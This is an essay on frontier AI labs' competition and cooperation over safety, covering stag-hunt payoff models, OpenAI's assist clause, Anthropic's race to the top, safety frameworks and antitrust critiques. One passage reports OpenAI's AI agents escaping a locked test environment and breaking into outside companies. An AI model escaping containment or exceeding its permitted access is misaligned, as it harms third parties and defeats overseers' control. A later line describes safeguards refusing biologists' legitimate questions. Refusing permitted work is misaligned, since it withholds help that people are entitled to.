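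Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Lab employees had issued similar warnings for years, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this one spread when so many others had not. Part of the answer may be that Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which made it harder for sceptics to dismiss his warning as advertising, as they often do with talk of doom. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The timing also helped, because OpenAI had just released a much stronger model and people were already arguing about it. Within days the heads of several labs, including Musk, had publicly endorsed slowing down.

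### Why attitudes changed

One explanation is that AI risk became a respectable subject, which fits the years up to 2018 well but does not explain why people turned against the labs. Each person with a reputation to lose who spoke about it, from Bostrom and Russell to Bengio and eventually the lab heads, made it safer for the next person to speak. By 2022 a researcher could say at any conference that AI might kill everyone, but Grace still found that proposing to slow the labs down was close to taboo. If anything, the subject's respectability had helped to produce that taboo, because so much of it came from the labs' hiring and goodwill.

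A second explanation is that the models got better and the danger became easier to see. Axios lists events from 2026 that support this. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause. In July OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later. Drafting had probably begun earlier, but the timing suggests that the incident helped to bring in signatures.

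Surveys of AI researchers complicate this explanation. AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences whether society should give AI safety research more priority than it then had. The share who said it should was 49% in 2016, 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Almost all of the rise came before ChatGPT, and the figure hardly changed in the year when ChatGPT, GPT-4 and both open letters came out. Because the question asks about priority relative to the present, a steady 70% could conceal rising support if safety research was also growing. The surveys also did not cover exactly the same population. Still, most of the researchers surveyed already wanted more priority for safety research before ChatGPT was released.

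AI researchers kept building systems that they feared. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) cited a survey in which nearly half of AI researchers saw a significant chance of extremely bad outcomes, including human extinction. Someone convinced of the danger by better evidence may still think the safest course is to join the most careful lab. To conclude that the labs needed outside restraint, people also had to lose confidence in how the labs behaved. The race after ChatGPT, the failure of OpenAI's board and the departures that followed gave them reason to.

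The third explanation is political and commercial pressure. A lab that slowed down alone would lose customers and investors, but a government scheme that slowed every lab would hurt it much less. An executive's call for restraint can therefore be both sincere and in the company's interest. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for compulsory outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A cruder suspicion is that the labs invented the fear of extinction to promote themselves. Krueger replies that AI safety existed before any of them. He is right about where the fear came from, but some people could still be using it for promotion now.

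Competitive pressure explains the form of the 2026 appeals better than it explains the fear behind them. The lab employees asked Washington to act on all the labs together, as people caught in a race would whether their motives were noble or commercial. But Coxon gained nothing by resigning, and Pachocki, who had a strong incentive to praise OpenAI's safeguards, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. More capable models seem to be the best explanation for the sudden change in 2026. The slower loss of trust in the labs began earlier and had more to do with what the companies did.

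### Respectability and distrust

The new respectability probably eased distrust among researchers. People from competing companies met at Puerto Rico and Asilomar, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* together in 2016, and signed the same statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, ten years later. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said when he signed it that he was glad to see a consensus across labs. Many of the signers had worked for more than one of the companies or had friends at the others, and they had less at stake in which company won than their chief executives did.

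As AI safety became a respectable concern, it mostly gave chief executives a new way to attack each other. In 2013, accusing a rival of ignoring the risk of extinction would have embarrassed the accuser. Ten years later it was a damaging charge, and companies could market their reputation for safety. Every lab could now justify its own haste as a precaution against a less careful rival. The people who did most to make safety respectable had hoped it would restrain the race, but they had less control than they expected over who would use the argument and for what purpose.

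They also did not settle what safety requires. In July 2026, shortly before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, other companies signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison noticed that Anthropic's name was missing. Three days later the company published its own position. In it, Amodei warned that criminals could use such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks and that authoritarian governments might overtake the United States, but he denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. Alexander and OpenAI's founders had argued over much the same trade-off in 2015. By 2026 the leading labs agreed that AI could be catastrophic, but they still disagreed about whether sharing it was more dangerous than letting a few companies keep it.

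## The case for cooperating with rivals

Labs that fear the same disaster have a reason to take precautions together. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, set out the case in detail in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They believed that many AI companies would like to build safer systems than competition allows. If they were right, each company would gain from a higher common standard, and the problem is making each one confident enough that the others will keep to it.

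They used "responsible development" to mean testing a system while building it, studying its likely effects on society, and being willing to delay or abandon it if the risk is too high. This takes time and money, and a company may never recover the cost through higher sales or fewer lawsuits.

### Why the market may pay for too little safety

In most industries, even a company that cares only about profit has reasons to make its products safe. Customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were all weaker for AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, and its maker may not be able to either. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, such as a defendant whom a biased risk-scoring tool misjudges in court. The threat of damages also deters companies less when the possible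 disaster is very large, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

Competition makes this worse if being first is valuable. The first company to market can lock in customers and secure scarce chips and researchers. When one lab cuts its testing to go faster, its rivals expect to fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. The labs may finish in about the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems. Drug companies also race one another, but according to the paper, they avoid this outcome most likely because regulation, liability and customers together keep safety above an acceptable minimum.

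The argument holds only if going first brings at least a moderate advantage, and the paper concedes that it may not. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that latecomers often do better than first movers.

The paper's treatment of motives is weaker. It models companies as caring only about profit and presents this as a kind of worst case, because other motives will "rarely push against" responsible development. The early history of the labs suggests that other motives sometimes do. A lab that thinks it is protecting the world from a rival has a reason to hurry that a purely commercial company lacks. In 2016, Musk urged OpenAI to hire faster because he was afraid of what DeepMind would do with powerful AI.

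### How much trust is enough

The paper reduces the problem to two labs, each of which can be careful or rush. It uses letters for the payoffs, but simple numbers show how much depends on a single payoff. The table gives one lab's payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Lab rushes | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If the rival will be careful with probability p, a careful lab's expected payoff is 4p, since it gets 4 if the rival is careful too and 0 otherwise.

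Suppose first that a lab gets a payoff of 3 from rushing when its rival is careful. If p is the chance that the rival is careful, rushing has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, and care has an expected payoff of 4p. Care is therefore the better choice when p is above two-thirds. A lab that puts p at 60% should rush (2.6 against 2.4), and a lab that puts it at 80% should be careful (3.2 against 2.8). This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt.

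If rushing against a careful rival instead yields 5, a lab that rushes can expect 2 + 3p. Being careful would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which even a lab that is certain its rival will be careful gets 5 by rushing and only 4 by being careful.

In both games the labs do better if both are careful than if both rush, so the games can look the same from outside, but they call for different remedies. In the assurance game, the labs may be rushing only because neither believes the other, and credible evidence of each lab's intentions could be enough to stop them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that evidence achieves nothing by itself, because a lab does better by rushing even if it knows its rival will be careful. The payoffs have to change. A lab that rushes gets 5 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival rushes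 too. A reliably imposed penalty of 2 for rushing would reduce those payoffs to 3 and 0, and care would then be the better choice however small the chance that the rival was careful too. Askell and colleagues note that any change to the payoffs that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the assurance game, but not the reverse. Someone unsure which game the labs are in therefore has a reason to work on penalties as well as trust.

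People disagree about which game the labs are playing largely because they disagree about how AI will develop. If the labs will compete for many years, a lab that rushes today gains 1 and then loses 2 in every later round in which its rival rushes in return. With these numbers, the threat of retaliation is enough to keep both labs careful as long as each round has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to another. Repetition can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. But if progress is so fast that the first lab to succeed gains a permanent lead, there may be no later round in which to retaliate. Beliefs about the technology's danger matter too, because a lab that thinks rushing could easily kill everyone, itself included, will value winning alone at less than 5.

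Distrust of a rival's aims makes cooperation harder even in the more favorable game. Suppose a lab thinks that losing to a rival that rushes would be a disaster and scores it at −4 instead of 0. It now needs to be more than 86% confident that the rival will be careful, up from 67%. Askell and colleagues note in a footnote that enmity between companies makes losing worse. The lab may also fear that the rival will win even if both are careful. If that fear lowers the value of mutual care from 4 to 3, no level of confidence makes care the better choice. The two labs would then be in a prisoner's dilemma even if each believed everything the other said about its precautions.

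With more labs, each one also needs more confidence in each of its rivals. This is because care may be worthwhile for a lab only when every rival is careful too. In that case, if a lab has four rivals that are each independently 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all four will be is about 66%, just short of the two-thirds the lab needs.

The model is crude in other ways, as its makers acknowledge. Real labs can be more or less careful, can fall short without meaning to, and may not know whether a competitor has kept an agreement.

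### How to make cooperation likelier

Labs have more reason to cooperate when they trust each other more, when they would benefit more from all being careful, or when all of them rushing would do more harm. It also helps if a lab loses less by being the only careful one and gains less by being the only one to rush. These conditions affect one another. A lab that shows more trust in a rival gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, and Askell and colleagues warn that suspicion can spread in the same way. They suggest that some forgiveness is useful, because otherwise a single mistake or misunderstanding could lead to repeated retaliation.

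They propose four strategies. The first is to correct false beliefs, especially the belief that the labs' interests conflict more than they do, and to avoid hostile rhetoric that could become self-fulfilling. The second is to work together on things many labs could use, such as datasets for safety research or defences against faked media. The third is to let outsiders see more of what labs do, for instance by explaining release decisions or admitting visitors. The fourth is to reward high standards, perhaps with public praise or early access to the newest computing hardware, and to penalise low ones, perhaps with fines.

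None of this would require the labs to stop competing on products. A price war is also a trap for the companies in it, but it benefits their customers, so the law rightly bars them from agreeing to end it. But when companies cut safety to keep up with one another, the public is worse off too.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, updates the case with a longer list of ways labs could cooperate. They could test one another's models, share reports of accidents and near misses, pool computing power for safety work, and agree to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold. Felstead's main concern is that fear of antitrust law may deter them. He also expects collaboration to reduce hostility, because each lab would gain a stake in the others' commitment to safety. That may be true of researchers, but it is less convincing about executives, since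 Altman and Amodei worked at the same lab for more than four years and parted as enemies.

### OpenAI as coordinator

Two years before the paper, the policy adviser Amodei had hired proposed that OpenAI coordinate the labs. A coordinator could be quite useful in an assurance game, because each lab could give the coordinator evidence it would rather not show a competitor, and the coordinator could reassure the others. But the other labs would have to trust the coordinator, and by 2017 OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for researchers and for the lead.

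The proposal led to Brockman's idea of selling the technology to governments, which would have used rivalry to raise money. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker, quoted in TheZvi's *OpenAI #16*, reported that people inside the lab called it the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told them that Brockman wanted to "set up, basically, a prisoner's dilemma" among nations, so that refusing to fund OpenAI would seem dangerous. Executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious. Even if he wasn't, the episode shows that a lab that needed billions of dollars would have struggled to act as a neutral go-between.

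### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made a much more specific commitment in its 2018 Charter. It said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". The next year, Askell and colleagues cited this commitment as a step a company could take to avoid a harmful race.

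If a leading lab believed the promise, it could finish its safety tests without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. OpenAI would give up the chance to win, but it would avoid a disaster that could hurt everyone.

The promise would apply only if OpenAI concluded that another project was close to AGI, would get there first, had good values and took safety seriously. It would not apply as long as OpenAI believed it was ahead. The Charter's example of a typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to "case-by-case agreements". The Charter doesn't say who judges whether a rival qualifies, so in practice OpenAI would decide. It would need to know a good deal about a rival's unpublished work to estimate that rival's chance of success.

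A lab that distrusts its rivals' aims can keep the promise to cooperate without ever acting on it. If the lab thinks every serious competitor has bad values, none will qualify. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever feared that both Hassabis and Musk might end up as dictators, and Amodei has since compared OpenAI to a tobacco company. The promise could still have mattered between labs that approved of each other's aims and were competing mostly for money.

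Microsoft may also have had some control over whether the clause could be used. Amodei's notes, as Tech Brew summarises them, show that keeping the clause was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. Farrow and Marantz reported that Altman agreed, but that Amodei then found a provision letting Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this, and Amodei now runs a competitor. The provision would have let Microsoft block the most complete kind of help, though not every kind.

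OpenAI kept citing the promise after it took Microsoft's money. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. By 2026 its status was unclear. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles* and left the promise out. He wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside. Yet in late June the Charter on OpenAI's website still included the promise. Altman had pledged to be open about when and why the company's principles changed, but he did not explain the omission in the new document.

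In the latest proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want labs to adopt the same limits so that cautious ones don't fall behind. No lab would have to help a rival win, which makes the plan easier to accept for people who distrust a rival's aims. But the plan relies heavily on rivals keeping to the limits, and Constantin notes that the two men did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

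### Cheating, free riding and secrecy

The most obvious objection is that a lab could promise to be careful and then cut corners. Askell and colleagues propose starting with small steps, so that a lab risks little at each stage and can stop if the other cheats. Outside inspection also helps, and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators in November 2026. Small steps work less well when one secret training run could decide the race, because a lab might behave well until the stakes were high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

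Labs also have good reasons to keep secrets. The evidence that would reassure a competitor may reveal product plans, private data or a method that criminals could use. Askell and colleagues reply that trust requires some openness but rarely full openness, and that a lab can explain how it makes decisions without publishing its code. This is a fair answer for routine safety practices, but it is less helpful to a lab that wants to know whether a rival is secretly training a more powerful model, since the rival would most want to hide that.

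A lab can free ride without breaking any promise, by using other labs' published safety research while its own staff work on capability. This matters little for some research, since a method that makes a competitor's model less dangerous also benefits the lab that shared it. It matters more when precautions slow the careful labs down, because the free rider then gains ground on them.

Other industries have had mixed success with this problem. American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, and suggest this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose meaningful penalties.

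## The case for leading the field and competing on safety

A developer that doubts its rivals will cooperate can still try to influence how they build AI by building it carefully itself and staying near the front of the field. Two of today's leading labs started from roughly this argument. Its first premise is that somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one group decides, so a group that stays out changes only who builds it. Because some of the likely builders would misuse the technology or be careless with it, a more careful group can do more good by building than by abstaining. The group also has to be close to the front, because a company two years behind has little influence over how others build the most dangerous systems. The last step, which people often leave out, is that the group's good influence must outweigh any harm it does by speeding everyone up.

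### Altman's version and Anthropic's

Altman argued for leading the field in a May 2015 email to Musk about developing AI before Google. His main safeguard was to have a nonprofit own the technology while its staff earned start-up-style pay, according to the copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. By November he planned for the bylaws to require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity, according to the emails OpenAI published.

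Altman also expected a lab to give him a better platform for discussing regulation. In June 2015 he proposed holding back a letter on regulation until the project was under way, when he could present it as the thoughts of someone doing the work. He suspected more people would support it then (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*).

Anthropic added a scientific reason for being near the front. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods don't work on small models. A lab that studied only weak models might therefore be solving the wrong problems. Anthropic admitted that such safety research could speed up dangerous technology, and said it generally didn't publish its work on making models more capable for that reason. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022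 and used it for safety research, releasing nothing until the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

Altman's plan could work only if OpenAI won, since a nonprofit can't share a technology that Google developed first. Anthropic's plan could work even if another lab won, provided that lab had adopted better safety practices by then. Matuschak objected in *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the 2023 post, that the post barely explained this part of the plan. It did not discuss why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, or how Anthropic would resist its enormous incentives to accelerate.

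Anthropic's argument about China is closer to Altman's original one. In a post about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic hoped that democracies would secure "a commanding lead" and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic distrusts the party's aims, and a Chinese lab could not change that by copying Anthropic's safety tests.

In a 2020 memo described by To Vima, Amodei set out an ideal of 75% "public good" and 25% "market", which helps to explain how he meant to pay for all this. A lab with no products could not have afforded frontier models for long. The market part has since become more important to the argument, because Amodei now thinks a successful company has more power to change its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published in September, he wrote that Anthropic had always spent "a substantial fraction" of its efforts on studying AI's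 risks, addressing them and informing the public. He gave no figure, so outsiders can't compare the company with his 2020 ideal.

### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei calls his theory of influence the "race to the top". He explained it most fully in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, that its detailed accounts of risk help the public oversee the industry, and that good practices attract good researchers, which gives competitors a reason to match those practices.

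Amodei wrote that Anthropic has hired many people who chose it because of some responsible practice. When one of them accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, he wrote, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

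The mechanism is plausible because researchers are scarce and labs pay heavily for them, as OpenAI did in 2015 to fend off DeepMind. A safety practice that attracts the same people for less pay would save a lab money. But Amodei names no practice, rival or date, so nobody can check his account against what those companies later did. Rivals may also become interested in a practice without adopting it. And job candidates can reward only what they can see, so a competitor will probably copy a published policy sooner than an expensive delay that few outsiders would notice.

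Amodei doesn't think competing on safety will be enough. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI systems acting on their own, and that "the only solution is legislation".

He also concedes the main difficulty, writing in November that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says a company that isn't leading can still have some effect, but a weaker one. Anthropic therefore has to speed up its rivals more if it wants more influence over their safety.

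### What spread, and why

The best test of the theory is the safety framework, a lab's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models reach set levels of capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces how the practice spread. At a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's first comparison, that August, covered three policies. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, and there were still twelve in December.

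Imitation probably explains some of the early adoption, since no law yet required a framework. But METR had supplied the idea, so Anthropic was also a follower, though a very quick one. Most of the twelve frameworks appeared only after the Seoul pledge, which suggests that government pressure mattered more than admiration for Anthropic. That pressure had limits. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework when METR compiled the list. They include the French lab Mistral and China's Zhipu, which makes the GLM models.

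The companies copied one another's frameworks only in part. All twelve described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but only eight said when they would halt development, and seven promised tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks and found that a company adopting every leading practice already in use at some competitor would get 54%, three times the median of about 18%. If the race to the top were as strong as Amodei believes, the median should have been much closer to 54%.

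Law explains more of the recent changes. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and the European Union's code of practice similarly asks its signatories to define levels of risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute thought the documents still had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

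Imitation and regulation partly overlap as explanations, though. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. Anthropic may therefore have influenced its rivals most by giving lawmakers a working example that they could impose on everyone. That still supports the case for a careful leader, but it also means the law may end up requiring little more than the labs already do.

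A more recent case is embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a lab. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting them. A White House accord then urged similar steps across the industry, and OpenAI began admitting its own evaluators in November. Two months is fast, but the government had again acted before the second lab did, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI was following Anthropic or the government.

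CA23 (2026), who attacks Anthropic's plan at length in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, grants that the company has probably made some of its competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been. This is better evidence than Amodei's own testimony, since CA23 had no reason to flatter Anthropic.

### One more racer

Critics of Google founded OpenAI, and critics of OpenAI founded Anthropic. Both groups meant to make the race safer, but each added a competitor to it. A lab that probably won't win does most of its good or harm through its effect on the other labs. As an invented example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% without a careful lab. The careful lab then joins, has a one-in-three chance of building the decisive system, and would halve the danger if it did. If the other labs didn't change, the overall risk would fall to about 17%. If the new competition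 made them hurry and raised the risk from their systems to 25%, the overall risk would return to 20%. If they instead copied the newcomer's precautions and the risk from their systems fell to 15%, the overall risk would be about 13%.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in the summer of 2026, thinks the harm may be larger. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that Anthropic had pushed the frontier forward and added to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to build AI that improves itself, and that Chinese labs had gained by training their models on Claude's output. Zarkesh also wrote that the company gradually allowed itself more. At first it was unsure whether to work on capability at all, later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and in the end it came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable.

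Amodei replies that a sizable number of companies can already build powerful AI, so what matters is how they build it. This is easier to defend now than it was in 2015, partly because people acted on the argument and founded more labs. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, published nine criticisms of Anthropic, including its $500 billion in deals for computing power and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer.

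The clearest of these involves Mythos, the model that could find and exploit old security flaws. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime it gave access only to a few organisations doing defensive security work. Amodei said the delay had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. This is evidence that a leader can use its lead for safety. It also shows how small that lead is, because by October Anthropic was saying that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting such flaws.

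In CA23's view, Anthropic is counting on a much larger pause later. On this reading, the company will race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then stop and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 predicts that the lead will be less than a month by then.

### Safety as a brand

Recruits and customers can reward a safer company only if they know it is safer, and Anthropic has been telling them so for some time. In May 2025 it put up billboards around San Francisco that read "AI that you can trust" and "The one without all the drama", which many people took as a reference to OpenAI's boardroom crisis. Its Super Bowl advertisements the next February had headlines such as "Betrayal" and "Treachery". *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) notes that Daniela Amodei denied they were about any company but Anthropic. Altman responded that Anthropic "serves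 an expensive product to rich people".

Advertising in chatbots has little to do with catastrophic risk, but the campaign fitted Anthropic's reported "healthy alternative" strategy. That strategy conflicts with the race to the top. If every competitor adopted Anthropic's precautions, the race to the top would have succeeded, but Anthropic's brand would have lost much of its value. A company that sells itself as the healthy choice does better when customers think its rivals' products are harmful. It therefore has less reason to notice when a rival improves, and the rival has less reason to believe that the company's criticism is about safety.

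Public criticism can be accurate and useful even when the critic profits from it, and a company whose precautions have been copied can stay ahead by adopting another. A company can also compete on safety without attacking its competitors, because business customers have their own reasons to pay for it. Fortune (2026) found that Anthropic's precautions had helped it win large corporate customers, because many of those precautions also made its models more reliable and easier to control.

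The market doesn't reward every precaution, however. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use this to win customers. Reliability is easier to sell than a model that refuses a biologist's legitimate question. Competition on safety is therefore likely to work best for precautions that companies already had a commercial reason to take.

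### Who judges the leader

Any AI developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals. Musk, Altman and Amodei have each thought it safer to build AI themselves than to leave it to a particular rival, and they can't all have been right. Zarkesh's sharpest criticism is that the argument for leading also affects how a company sees its competitors. If Anthropic justifies its speed by saying that nobody else can be trusted to lead, thinking better of OpenAI makes that speed harder to defend. Zarkesh thought this gave the company an incentive to stay pessimistic about its competitors. Staff who had built their identities around doing good, Zarkesh said, found the alternative extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider. Zarkesh recognised the extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving.

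This is one former employee's account, and a pessimistic view of OpenAI could still be correct. Zarkesh also considers Anthropic's founders sincere and gives the company much credit for its recent sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run.

Costly decisions are the best answer to the charge of self-deception, since a company that only wanted to win would avoid them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the decisions Amodei listed were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled three of Calvin's points better. He defended the changes to its safety framework, which had dropped a promise to hold back unilaterally, as necessary flexibility. But if the leading company can revise a commitment when it becomes inconvenient, it still decides for itself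 whether to hold back. The same is true of Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares of MIRI says he has no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you would build it more safely than your competitors. But he thinks anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Amodei could point to his calls for legislation and a slower pace, but Soares finds these inadequate from someone who changed the subject when asked on television whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans.

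Embedded evaluators take over some of the judging from the company, but they can't make a rival follow its example. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh argued that setting an example may have little effect on other labs without trust and cooperation. Recruiting is a partial exception, because a lab that despises Anthropic still loses the researchers who leave to work there. A shared limit on training is harder to agree on, since any version would suit some labs better than others. If OpenAI suspects that Anthropic chose a version to suit itself, OpenAI has a reason to refuse even a good limit.

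## The case against relying on agreements among the labs

Whether labs cooperate or compete on safety, they still decide among themselves how careful to be. Many critics object to this, though they agree on little else. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Some critics answered that the government should set the rules and punish companies that broke them. Others thought nobody should be building such systems at any speed. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, told the labs to slow down if they liked but not to form a cartel. Defenders of smaller developers expected safety rules to protect the biggest firms.

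### Rules with penalties behind them

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who writes about technology and politics, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can push labs into a race to the bottom. He also believes that Amodei means what he says. But he doubts that good intentions will prevail when safety conflicts with the business, and he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

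Amodei's essay proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier lab, common rules for labs in democracies, and coordination with China. Karpf finds all three proposals appealing in outline. But he objects that each, as written, would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise any of them once they became inconvenient, as it had already done with its safety framework.

Karpf's most detailed objection concerns the evaluators. Amodei had cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law makes them, and take them seriously because heavy fines may follow. An evaluator invited by Anthropic can't fine it. Karpf also objects that evaluators would be paid much less than Anthropic's staff. He often sees the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that an evaluator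 who earns a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk will eventually apply for a job there. The money to match those salaries would have to come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. The comparison supports a narrower point than he makes. American law already required Enron to hire an outside auditor, and that requirement alone did not keep the auditor honest. It probably mattered more that Enron chose Andersen and paid it well. A law on AI evaluators would have to stop labs from choosing or paying their own evaluators.

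Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Such an exemption would let competitors make an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid. Hanley and Rao do not reject safety talks between labs, but they want controls on how the talks are structured and see them as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

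The request for an antitrust exemption looks suspicious if the labs could hold useful talks without one. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum about the issue, and almost none of them wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought the major developers had already shown that they lack the incentives to keep AI safe, and preferred regulation in advance.

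The scope of an exemption affects how easily companies could abuse it. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July 2026 would cover labs that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have also sought a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. It is much easier to see how companies could abuse the broad exemption, because an agreement to release new products more slowly can also keep prices up.

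People who favour cooperation reply that the labs' caution may be genuine. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that fear of antitrust law deters even harmless cooperation. It suggests legal safe harbours for defined kinds of safety work, perhaps copying the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. This is a good answer for test results and accident reports, but it is less persuasive for a shared limit on training, which could harm customers much more.

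They can also reply that public rules need a government willing to make them. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump dismissed the idea that runaway AI threatened humanity. Karpf is also slightly unfair to Amodei, who wants Congress to require transparency and outside audits and does not propose to leave everything to the labs. Karpf answers that Anthropic wants the government to impose Anthropic's existing practices on everyone. Such a rule would require little change from Anthropic, and outsiders would learn almost nothing from it about how the company would behave under a rule it disliked.

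The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology firms, gives another reason not to rely on such requests in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. Companies insisted throughout 2023 that they favoured regulation, and the institute now calls their policy promises "fickle".

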